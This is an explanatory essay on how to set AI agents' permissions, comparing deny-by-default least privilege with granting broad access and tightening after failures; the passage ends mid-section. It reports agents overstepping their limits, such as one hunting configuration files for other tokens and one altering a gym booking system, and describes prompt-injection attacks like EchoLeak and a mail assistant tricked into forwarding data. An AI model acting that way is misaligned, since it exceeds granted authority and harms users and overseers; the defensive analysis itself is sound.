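# Restriction-first and incident-driven permissions for AI agents

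## What permissions an AI agent holds and two ways to set them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a database. It needs access to files, accounts, networks or commands to do useful work. A permission is the technical ability to perform an action on a resource, and whoever deploys an agent decides which permissions it holds. A restriction-first deployer denies everything by default, grants the minimum before deployment, and widens access only when the agent is shown to need more for its work. An incident-driven deployer grants broad access so that work can proceed, then restricts the access that failures show to be dangerous.

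The same choice exists for ordinary software, but it is harder for agents. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, and its developer can inspect the code to see which permissions those jobs use. An agent has no such code to inspect. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent starts from a plain-language request, which can change halfway through, so the right permissions depend on the task.

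### From a proposed action to a real one

A language model on its own only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, explains how an application turns that text into actions. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools with the inputs each one takes. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The application, not the model, runs the operation and sends back the result. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

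Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test that checks whether an invoice total includes sales tax. The agent runs on the developer's laptop. It can use the company's code repository, a shell, an open network connection, and a configuration file containing a token for the customer database that the whole team shares. The model proposes the command that runs the tests. The surrounding software runs the command under the developer's user account and returns the error message to the model, which proposes an edit to the tax calculation.

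If the model proposes a database query instead, the software runs a command that sends the query and the token to the database server, which checks what the token allows. The token is a credential, meaning a key, token or password that carries permissions and works for whoever presents it, so the server cannot distinguish between the developer, the agent and a thief.

Besides the model, only the surrounding software and the target system can stop an action. If the software runs every action the model proposes and the agent's credential permits every operation on the target system, the model's output alone determines what happens. *AgentCap* (2026), which proposes a checkpoint between agents and their tools, describes this as the collapse of the separation between proposing an action and authorising it, which conventional security treats as fundamental.

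For the tax fix, the agent has to read the code, edit a file or two and run the tests, and it may have to download a package. If the tests use made-up invoices, it does not need the customer database. But its permissions also let it delete any file the developer can delete, overwrite colleagues' work in the shared repository, send the source code to any web server, and read, alter or erase customer records. This agent is over-privileged, meaning it holds permissions its work does not use.

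A real access token can give an agent far more permissions than its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to the code-hosting site GitHub through an older type of token. That token gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository open to the user. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes only two read-only tools.

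### Instructions, ability and authorisation

People often confuse three things when they discuss what an agent "may" do: the instructions it receives, the actions its permissions make possible, and the actions that the people responsible for a resource have agreed to. For example, a developer might tell an agent to fix a test while the agent holds a token that lets it erase customer records, even though nobody at the company has agreed to let it do so.

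Adding "do not touch the database" to a request changes an agent's instructions but not what it is able to do. According to the permissions documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the software enforces the permission rules, and instructions only affect what the model attempts.

An agent can also receive an instruction from someone who lacks the authority to give it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions let it delete the logs, and it does so, although the insider has no authority to order it.

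Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, adds that an employee with the access and formal approval to do something will sometimes hold back because the circumstances make it a bad idea. Organisations cannot assume that an agent will do the same.

Explicit instructions help a great deal to keep an agent within its task, at least when nobody is attacking the agent. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests in small prepared environments and counted the runs in which an agent went beyond what the request covered. One request was to tidy a directory of five files, one of which held the only copy of a set of production passwords and keys. When the prompt spelled out what the user consented to, Claude Code overstepped in none of the runs. When the researchers removed that statement and changed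 nothing else, it overstepped in 17.1% of them. But users rarely list what is off-limits, and the agent was able to delete the file of passwords and keys with either prompt.

### Sandboxes, approval prompts and how long a grant lasts

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks an agent can reach. An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one action before it runs. According to *Sandbox*, an OpenAI guide to the company's coding agent Codex, the sandbox sets the technical boundary, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. If the sandbox confines writing to the repository and switches the network off, the coding agent can edit the tax code and rerun the tests without interrupting anyone, but downloading a package would bring up a prompt. Those are the default limits when Codex runs on a developer's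 own machine, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In the cloud version, the system also removes stored secrets before the agent starts work.

Sandboxes differ a good deal in what they cover. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a default in which shell commands can write only inside the working directory but can read almost the whole computer. Under this default, the coding agent could not damage files elsewhere on the laptop, but it could read the database token. The guide warns that a sandbox needs both file and network isolation. A compromised agent with open network access could send out the files it reads, including the token, and one that can change system files could alter them to gain network access. Anthropic's newer documentation adds that the sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and that it covers shell commands and the processes they start but not the agent's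 built-in file tools. It also describes a separate setting that keeps credentials away from sandboxed commands.

Approvals differ in how long they last. When Claude Code asks whether it may run the test command, a plain "yes" covers that one run. The user can instead tell it not to ask again, and Anthropic explains that Claude Code then saves a rule that also applies to future sessions in the same repository. The saved rule is standing access, a permission that stays in force between tasks. The database token is also standing access, since it stays in its file whether or not anyone is working on the database. A just-in-time grant is a permission issued for one task or period that then expires, such as a database token that works for an hour. Permission creep is the buildup of standing access that nobody removes. Some products also let a separate model, called an automated reviewer, answer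 the prompt in a person's place.

The blast radius of an agent is the most damage it could do with the permissions it holds, however unlikely that damage is. For the coding agent on the open laptop, this includes losing or publishing the entire customer database. Without the token and network access, the agent could damage only files on one laptop, and the team could restore most of the code from the shared repository.

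Reviewing permissions one at a time will not always show how much damage an agent could do. Parkinson and colleagues stress that private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside are dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that reads web pages and private code can do little with a malicious instruction unless it can also send the code out.

### The same agent under each approach

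Restriction-first applies the principle of least privilege, which computer scientists formulated in the 1970s. Under this principle, every program and user should hold only the permissions its job needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers limit an agent's permissions to its current task and require explicit authorisation for any broader ones.

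*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents are valuable because they work flexibly, which tempts developers to give them a wide range of tools and credentials at the start. Products make this easy. Codex has a full-access mode with no sandbox or approval prompts, and Claude Code has a mode that skips the prompts, although both vendors warn users to be careful with these modes.

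| Resource | What the tax fix needs | Restriction-first, day one | Incident-driven, day one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repository | Read the code, edit a file or two | Read and edit the local copy | Everything the developer can do, including changes to the shared copy |
| Shell | The test command | Tests and read-only commands run freely; anything else brings up a prompt | Any command, no prompts |
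| Network | Perhaps one package download | Off | On |
| Database token | Nothing | Unreadable for the agent | Left in the configuration file |

OpenAI's set-up is similar to the restriction-first approach but less strict. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Some read-only commands, such as those for viewing proposed code changes, run without approval even outside the sandbox.

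Suppose the incident-driven agent concludes that an outdated table is causing the failure, and runs a script that restructures the shared customer database. The team restores a backup. They could then add a rule that blocks the script, which is quick but fairly weak, because such rules match the text of a command. In Anthropic's example, a rule against `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository, would not block the same command written as `git -C . push`. A better fix is to replace the token with a read-only one, because the database server will then refuse the change however the agent writes the command. With either fix, the network stays open because this incident did not involve it.

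The restriction-first agent could not have made that mistake, because it never had the token. Its first problem is more likely to be a false denial, where a control blocks a legitimate action. For example, if the corrected code needs a newer version of a tax library, the download fails until the developer notices and allows the package site. The agent can still do harm with the permissions it has, such as by overwriting unsaved work, and its owner would presumably tighten access afterwards. Permissions therefore change in response to events under both approaches, but restriction-first requires someone to show a need before a permission is granted, while incident-driven rules leave a permission in place until someone shows harm.

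AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a variant in its guidance on access management. It recommends least privilege, but says customers might start with broad permissions while they learn what their work requires, and then reduce them. Customers can base these reductions on the permissions their work uses, without waiting for an accident.

### Four reasons an agent may do harm

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

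The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the goal and is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other tokens. The coding agent would do the same if it took the database token because a test could not connect.

An AI agent may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. For example, it might reset the customer database after mistaking it for a test copy.

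An attacker may hijack the agent by planting instructions in something it reads, which is called prompt injection. For example, the notes for a package it looks up might include an instruction to send the configuration file to some web address. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists prompt injection among the risks that led the company to turn off internet access by default for Codex's cloud tasks. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case in which an instruction in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private repositories.

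The model may also be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the March post that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model for it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list it as a risk and note that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception.

The examples Anthropic chose from its log, including deleted remote branches and attempted changes to a production database, are all cases of overeagerness. That probably reflects the log's source, since agents working for a company's own engineers may encounter fewer hostile web pages than agents elsewhere.

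Limits on permissions apply to all four causes because they restrict what an agent can do, regardless of why it tries. If the coding agent has no usable token, the database server rejects its requests whether the agent was overeager, confused, hijacked or misaligned. Anthropic likewise concludes that the defence in every case is to block the action.

Remedies aimed at the model address fewer risks. Clear instructions restrain an overeager agent, as the experiment with the consent statement showed, but planted instructions compete with them and a misaligned model may disregard them. Training helps but does not give certainty. Christodorescu and colleagues note that if a model-based check correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%.

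The experiments by Qu and colleagues also suggest that the software around a model matters at least as much as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on which agent product it ran in. The rates were lowest in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. However, the scoring did not account for whether the agent finished the task, so some of OpenHands' advantage may come from doing less.

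Permissions cannot prevent harm that an agent can do with the access its job requires. An agent that can edit the repository to fix the tax calculation can also delete the failing test or slip a flaw into the code. A limit also works only if it covers every route to the access it is meant to block. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as everything it can bring about, directly or through any credential within its reach. By that definition, taking away the database token does not reduce the agent's authority if the agent can read a copy in another file.

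## The case for granting the minimum first

The main principle behind restriction-first dates from a time when many people shared one computer. Multics was an early shared system, and its designers put considerable effort into security. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), a review of this history, Jerome Saltzer described its security mechanisms in a 1974 article and listed five design principles he saw in them. A year later, he and Michael Schroeder expanded the article into a tutorial with eight principles.

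Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, noted that many of the most widely used commercial systems of the time could not stop a determined user from accessing everything stored on them. Systems designed for security also had flaws, and testers had broken into many of them. Since nobody knew how to build a flawless system, Saltzer and Schroeder offered principles to make flaws rarer and less serious.

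"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) argues that programs and users "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", a principle it calls least privilege. The main reason it gives is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. Least privilege also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have been responsible.

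Their tutorial opens with the example of an airline. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings, and a boarding agent can also print the passenger lists for his own flights. The airline might keep those lists from reservation agents, even if it trusts them, so that the right level of management decides how to handle a police request for one.

### Why a mistaken refusal is safer than a mistaken grant

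Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. The system refuses everything except what someone has listed as allowed, instead of allowing everything except what someone has listed as forbidden. In a large system, people will not think carefully enough about some files, and refusing access by default keeps those files closed.

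Saltzer and Schroeder also considered how people discover mistakes. If someone leaves a necessary file off the list of allowed files, the next person who needs it cannot work and complains. They called this "a safe situation, since it will be quickly detected". Leaving a sensitive file off the list of forbidden files doesn't interrupt anyone's work, and people seldom try to open files they don't need for their work, so the gap "may go unnoticed in normal use".

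In the invoice example, a restriction-first team that forgets to allow the package site will find out at the first download, while an incident-driven team that forgets about the database token could go months without noticing.

This reasoning applies slightly less well to agents. A refusal counts as detected only when a person sees it, and an agent may first look for a way around it, as one in Anthropic's log did when it searched for other tokens. Qu and colleagues found that agents also stray from their tasks in ordinary use, so people may notice an excessive grant sooner than they would with conventional software, though they may notice it because the agent has deleted something.

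Saltzer and Schroeder also considered an idea close to the incident-driven approach, which they called compromise recording. The system reliably records breaches instead of preventing all of them. Such a record can be useful because an army that knows the enemy has seen its plan can draw up another. They doubted that computers could guarantee a reliable record, because a clever attacker can undo the damage to a system and alter its records, whereas a burglar leaves a broken filing cabinet behind. Deployers can reduce this problem by keeping the logs where the agent cannot write to them, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend.

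### The confused deputy

Least privilege removes permissions that a program does not need, but a program can still do harm with a permission it needs by using it on behalf of the wrong person. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" about this from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and saved them in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files there. That directory also held the company's billing records.

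One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there, found that it could, and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the customer who ran it and some from Tymshare, and it could not indicate which it was using for a particular request.

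Making the compiler reject the name of the billing file would have left other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The engineers instead added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy recalled that each new clause allowing programs to open files created security holes in previously secure programs, while each new restriction broke legitimate ones. His experience counts against fixing permissions one incident at a time.

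Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants access to it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would hand over another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over, and knowing the file's name would be useless. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control.

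An agent that reads email or web pages is in much the same position as the compiler, because it acts with its user's authority and takes in text from strangers. The agent's task is harder because it receives the user's request and the stranger's text together and has to work out which to follow, whereas the compiler received the file name in a slot meant for file names.

Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives an example based on EchoLeak, a real attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sends a company an email containing hidden instructions. When an employee later asks the assistant to summarise the thread, it sends earlier emails and attachments to the attacker. The attacker had no access to those emails, but the assistant did because the employee did.

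The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar scenario. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one of the agent's minor tools and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Nobody has tampered with the logs in this case, but the activity in them looks like a trusted agent's usual work, which delays detection.

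Narrower permissions would stop some of these attacks. An assistant with permission only to read one mailbox cannot forward a message, even if the message contains hidden instructions to do so. But an assistant that answers messages for the user needs permission to both read and send, and an attacker can exploit that combination.

### The argument applied to agents

Advocates of restriction-first seldom lay out their whole argument in one place, but it amounts to this:

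- A permission that the work does not use brings no benefit and adds to the damage an agent could do.
- An agent can act faster than a person can notice and intervene.
- Instructions influence an agent's behaviour but do not enforce a limit.
- Some of the harm an agent can do is irreversible.
- Deployers should therefore withhold each permission until the work needs it.

The claim about unused permissions is easiest to accept when the job is fixed. In *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks, describes a tool that only reads data but connects to a database through an account that can also change and delete records. The tool would work just as well with a read-only account, so the extra permissions add only risk. The claim is harder to apply to an agent whose next task is unknown, because the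 agent may later need a permission it has never used. Researchers have built systems that try to compute a task's minimum permissions in advance.

An agent's speed weakens the main alternative to granting minimal permissions, which is to watch the agent and step in. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can outpace human monitoring. OWASP accordingly lists monitoring and rate limits as ways to reduce damage, separately from the measures that prevent it. A rate limit can still help a great deal. If an agent can delete only ten records a minute, the team has some chance of stopping it before it empties the database. Rate limits help less when a single action can do serious harm, so speed is most worrying in those cases.

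The point about instructions has the most support. OWASP advises developers to "implement authorization in downstream systems rather than relying on an LLM" to decide which actions are allowed. Steve Wilson founded OWASP's list of risks for language model applications. In OWASP's September 2026 announcement of the list's new edition, he said security has to be based on the assumption that "AI will sometimes fail or be fooled".

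It is less clear how often attackers fool agents outside the laboratory. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first on the OWASP list for the third year running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports relatively few recorded cases. Recorded incidents give stronger support to excessive agency, a broader category that covers damaging actions by a malfunctioning model, whatever the cause. It rose from sixth in 2025 to third in 2026. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that supports the project, said expert judgement and the incident data agreed most clearly on this risk.

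Even minor harm can be irreversible. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Leaks can be much worse, because a company can replace a leaked token but cannot make its customers' records secret again.

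These claims leave out the harm of withholding a permission that the agent turns out to need, so they do not quite establish the conclusion. Roughly, a deployer should withhold a permission when the chance of misuse times the resulting harm is greater than the chance that the agent will need the permission times the harm of refusing it.

Suppose one task in 50 needs the database token and each refusal delays the work by ten minutes. Withholding the token then adds an average of 12 seconds per task. If the agent would misuse the token in one task in 10,000, and the cleanup would take 500 hours, granting it adds an average of three minutes per task, so withholding it is clearly better. But if the chance of misuse is one in a million, granting it adds less than two seconds per task and is the better choice.

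These numbers are invented, and a real deployer would struggle to estimate them, but the comparison shows where the argument is strong. Speed and irreversibility increase the damage, and the weakness of instructions makes misuse more likely. The case for waiting is strong for write access to a shared customer database, but there is almost no case for it with read access to public documentation.

### What current guidance recommends

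Government agencies give some of the strictest advice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in a bulletin on 1 May 2026. The agencies recommend never granting agentic AI "broad or unrestricted access" and using it only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many companies' coding agents arguably go beyond such tasks already, since they work on valuable source code.

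The agencies want systems to check an agent's authority at every request. If a system checks only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an approval that no longer applies. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the same requirement in 1975 and called it complete mediation. The agencies also recommend that deployers prevent agents from changing their own privileges, and that designers or operators decide which actions need a person's approval, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. They advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature.

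OWASP's advice is more about how to build the agent. It distinguishes excessive functionality (tools the agent does not need), excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Its main example is an assistant that summarises incoming mail, using a plugin that can also send messages. An attacker sends an email instructing the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The developer could choose a plugin that only reads mail, connect it with a read-only credential, or require the user to press "send". Any of these would stop the assistant from forwarding the information by itself.

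OWASP also recommends avoiding open-ended tools such as a shell where possible. If an application only has to write a file, the developer can build a tool that does only that. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, writes bluntly in his slides, "Don't give agents broad privileges or open-ended tools." This is good advice for a mail assistant, but a coding agent would lose much of its value without a shell, so its deployer would do better to keep the shell and confine it in a sandbox.

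In December 2025 OWASP added a separate risk list for AI agents. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the list introduced a principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the contributors designed the entries in response to incidents, including attacks that used an agent's legitimate tools destructively. So restriction-first advice also depends on learning from failures, but a deployer that follows it can learn from other organisations' failures before having any of its own.

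More detailed guidance from Microsoft, published in July 2026, describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because this is quick and the job seems to involve only reading. The team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants it more write access than intended. Microsoft advises teams to define roles around small units of work, such as "Create a draft ticket", and to "use different roles (or different tools) for read versus write". It also recommends that deleting data, exporting it and changing privileges each require a step-up approval, meaning an extra authorisation for that action.

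Microsoft also advises limiting each role by resource, data type and operation. The invoice agent might get a role that lets it read and edit one repository but not export anything. If the fix turned out to involve the database, the developer could activate a second role, limited to one table for one hour. Microsoft recommends checking what an agent's roles allow in combination.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) deals with the combination that Parkinson and colleagues warned about. Under this rule, an agent may have no more than two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a reliable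 way to detect and refuse prompt injection. It gives these examples:

| Agent | What the agent can do | What Meta restricts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel assistant | Search the web and use the customer's private information | The customer confirms every booking or payment, and the agent cannot visit web addresses that it has constructed itself |
| Web research assistant | Read pages and send requests to arbitrary sites | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's saved sessions |
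| Internal coding agent | Change some production systems | A filter admits data according to who wrote it |

An agent can sometimes switch between these arrangements partway through a session. For example, it might research a problem on the internet, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

The rule addresses the case of a mail assistant that has good reason both to read and to send mail, which least privilege alone does not. However, the internal coding agent in Meta's example satisfies the rule and could still destroy a production system by mistake. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it "a supplement" to principles such as least privilege.

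### Whether people will use it

Saltzer and Schroeder list ease of use, which they call psychological acceptability, alongside least privilege. They wanted designers to make protection simple enough "that users routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". They added that users will make errors if they have to translate what they want to protect into a radically different specification language.

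By this standard, restriction-first often does badly. A developer who wants an agent to fix a tax calculation has to specify the directories, commands, network addresses and token scopes it needs. Microsoft's recommendations for each agent include a dedicated identity, a named owner, a documented purpose, task-based roles, a list of approved tools and detailed logs. Busy people will be tempted to skip much of this. In the advocates' own examples, the organisation with the procurement agent grants broad access "to reduce friction", and Microsoft warns about teams that hand out administrator roles to get a pilot moving. A strict limit that people abandon under deadline pressure may protect them less than a looser one that they keep.

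Advocates reply that better design can remove much of the friction. Microsoft suggests giving an agent a minimal role, raising its privileges for a limited time when a workflow needs more, and then automatically returning it to the minimum. The developer then does not have to foresee every need. A role called "Create a draft ticket" is also closer to how people think about their work than a list of technical scopes.

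Hardy's experience gives this reply some support. His team feared that capabilities would fill most of the computer's storage, but capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms that the resulting systems were usually smaller. With a capability, pointing to a file and granting access to it are the same act. Similarly, a person who gives an agent only one spreadsheet has told it what to work on and limited its access without writing a rule.

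This works well when people can point to what the task requires. It helps less with a request such as "find out why customers are cancelling", where finding the relevant records is part of the job. The agent would have to keep asking for more access, and people who receive many requests may approve them without reading them. Microsoft offers no figures on how often agents would need extra access or how long they would wait for it, so it is hard to know how much friction its design would remove.

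Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles "serve best as warnings", not as absolute rules. In their view, a designer who violates one should check carefully that the resulting trouble is unimportant or under control. A deployer could give an agent broad access and still meet that standard, but only after examining what the agent could do with it.

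## The case for granting broadly and tightening after failures

Security systems reduce the risks of granting access, but refusing access has risks too. *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) gives the example of an employee who comes in early to print a project proposal before a deadline. Someone has changed the printer's configuration, so nothing prints, and the system administrator is unavailable. Ordinary users should not normally edit the configuration file, but here that rule makes the employee miss the deadline.

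Povey's answer, known as optimistic security, sorts actions into three groups. Legitimate actions are those the rules explicitly allow, and dangerous actions are those the rules explicitly forbid, which the system still blocks. Questionable actions may be reasonable but need privileges that the user does not normally have. A conventional system refuses these unless an administrator is available or has foreseen the need. Povey's system allows and records them, and the administrator judges them afterwards. If an action was unreasonable, the administrator can reverse it, then warn or punish the user or withdraw that privilege.

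Reversing an action takes preparation. Povey's system runs a questionable procedure only if an administrator has certified that a second procedure can undo its effects. It also authenticates every user and keeps a log that nobody can rewrite, detailed enough to reconstruct and reverse each action. His prototype intercepted programs' requests to the operating system and could restore files the programs had changed.

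Povey thought this suited urgent, collaborative work such as health care, but not accounting, where the risk of fraud outweighs the benefit. He also suggested running untrusted programs this way, as long as the system can detect and reverse their changes to files. A coding agent that edits a repository meets that condition fairly well, but an agent that sends email does not, because a message can't be undone once the recipient has read it.

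### Emergency access in hospitals

Hospitals have for years used a similar idea called break-glass access, which lets clinicians bypass access rules in an emergency. The name comes from the glass that people break to reach a fire alarm. The doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) explains that clinicians need this option because care is often unpredictable and hard to map to strict rules.

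In *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues studied a large hospital in Porto. Portuguese law lets only a predefined group of professionals see patients' genetic reports. From May 2009, anyone else who tried to open one saw a warning about the law and had to give a reason before continuing. By the end of 2012, people outside the group had made 5,608 attempts and gone ahead with 55% of them. Before the hospital introduced the warning, all 842 such attempts had succeeded.

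A warning and a record therefore stopped almost half of the attempts without locking anyone out. Among those who gave up, the counts don't distinguish people who were merely curious from doctors who needed the report.

From the logs, the hospital also seems to have drawn up the wrong list. People outside the authorised group made 91% of all attempts, and their most common written-in reason was that they were treating the patient and had ordered the test. One user broke the glass 131 times between 2009 and 2012, always choosing the reason "I belong or should belong to the authorised group". The hospital should presumably have added this user to the group or told them to stop, but it seems to have done neither.

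Reviewing the overrides can also become impossible. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined a hospital where staff used overrides too often for them to count as exceptions. The log was so large, and the stated reasons so uninformative, that checking it for misuse was not feasible. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users had authorised themselves to open records, covering about half of 100,000 patients' records. When overrides are this common, staff effectively have broad access and only need to fill in a form to use it.

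### Letting people decide and checking later

Strict rules can also lead people to work around them. *Laissez-faire File Sharing* (Johnson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2009) describes how office workers email a document, carry it on a USB stick or lend a colleague their password when the company's file system stops them from sharing it. The company can then no longer see who reads the document, back it up or keep it secure, so an overly strict policy can harm security as well as productivity.

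The proposal would let the owner of each file decide who may use it, including people outside the organisation. Owners should not have to give up any rights by storing a file in the system. They should be able to see who has access, rely on the system to enforce their choices, and share without needless obstacles. The argument draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's view that central planners lack the knowledge that people on the spot have.

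Johnson and colleagues stress that their approach does not have to mean looser access. An owner who can add a reader with one click can keep a file private at first with little inconvenience. They built an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program that detected when a recipient could not open a linked file and offered to grant access. Applied to agents, their argument supports letting the developer who knows the task, rather than a central security team, set the permissions, and that developer might well choose narrow ones.

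Zhao and Johnson (a different Johnson) take a more economic approach in *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* (2010). Employees start with a basic level of access and can raise it without prior approval. The firm later audits these decisions and penalises abuse. Zhao and Johnson use a game-theoretic model to show that this can control both excessive and insufficient access.

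A simplified calculation shows how audits can replace approvals. Suppose an employee could gain $300 by misusing some data, the firm audits one escalation in 20, and the penalty for abuse is $10,000. The expected penalty is $500, which is more than the employee would gain. An employee with a legitimate reason expects no penalty and goes ahead, so the firm doesn't have to work out in advance who needs what.

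The Tuck School of Business' *A Longer Leash*, an article about the model, also cites a 2008 study of an investment bank in which 50% to 90% of employees had more access than they should. If least privilege fails this badly in practice, firms that reject audited broad access may realistically end up with broad access that nobody audits. *A Longer Leash* warns against using escalation for a firm's most sensitive information.

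### The argument and what it depends on

The case for broad access starts with the difficulty of listing in advance what an agent will need. Oso, which sells authorisation software, argues for deny-by-default in *How to Prevent Over-Permissioned Agents* (2026), but accepts that an agent discovers its workflow as it goes. A deployer who grants only the minimum must therefore guess what that is, and some wrong guesses will block legitimate work.

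Organisations rarely measure what they lose when access rules are too strict. Johnson and colleagues criticise a US government-funded report on the economic benefits of role-based access, which assigns permissions by job. The report measured administrators' time but left out the legitimate actions that the rules blocked, most of users' waiting time, and the workarounds users adopted. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) compares too little access to a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unusable, except that the victims are "people trying to do their jobs".

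Real use also shows where limits are worth having. Johnson and colleagues point to Wikipedia, which lets people edit freely, keeps every earlier version, and reserves heavier controls for entries that prove controversial. Anyone trying to list those entries in advance would probably restrict many harmless ones and miss some of the controversial ones. Wikipedia can wait for problems to appear because editors can easily restore the old text. Much of a coding agent's work is also easy to undo.

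Suppose a team grants an agent 40 permissions, and two of them eventually cause one accident each, which takes 20 hours to repair. If the team withdraws each of those permissions after its first accident, it loses 40 hours in total. Tighter limits that delayed work by ten minutes every working day would lose the team about 40 hours every year, so from the second year the broad grant would have lost less time overall. These figures are invented, but the result depends on four conditions that any team using incident-driven permissions has to meet.

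**Losses are bounded.** If an accident makes the customer database public, the time saved by avoiding delays will not make up for it. Povey's ban on dangerous actions and Zhao and Johnson's exclusion of highly sensitive data both limit losses.

**Failures are noticed soon.** Until someone notices, the same permission can go on causing harm, as with a slow leak of customer records.

To tighten access after a failure, the team needs to be able to trace the cause to a permission. If the agent shares the developer's account, the team might confuse the agent's actions with the developer's and remove the wrong access, or blame the model and remove none.

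**The fix is applied.** Otherwise the team pays for the same accident again and has learned nothing useful from the first one.

Even a deployer who meets all four conditions learns only about failures that have happened. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, note that OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few rare but dangerous situations, so they added artificial ones when testing their safeguards. An incident-driven deployer could likewise stage some failures in a test environment, which is much less damaging than waiting for them to happen in real use.

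### Classified networks before and after the 2010 leaks

The US government tried something close to this approach with its classified networks. According to Johnson and colleagues, the 9/11 Commission criticised the assumption that the risk of accidental disclosure outweighs the benefits of wider sharing. Agencies then gave diplomatic, military and intelligence staff easier access to more information. Much of it was on SIPRNet, a sort of classified internet with 400,000 to 500,000 users in the Defense Department. In *Joint Statement for the Record*, Takai and Ferguson (2011) told the Senate for the department that a large amount of data had little or no access control.

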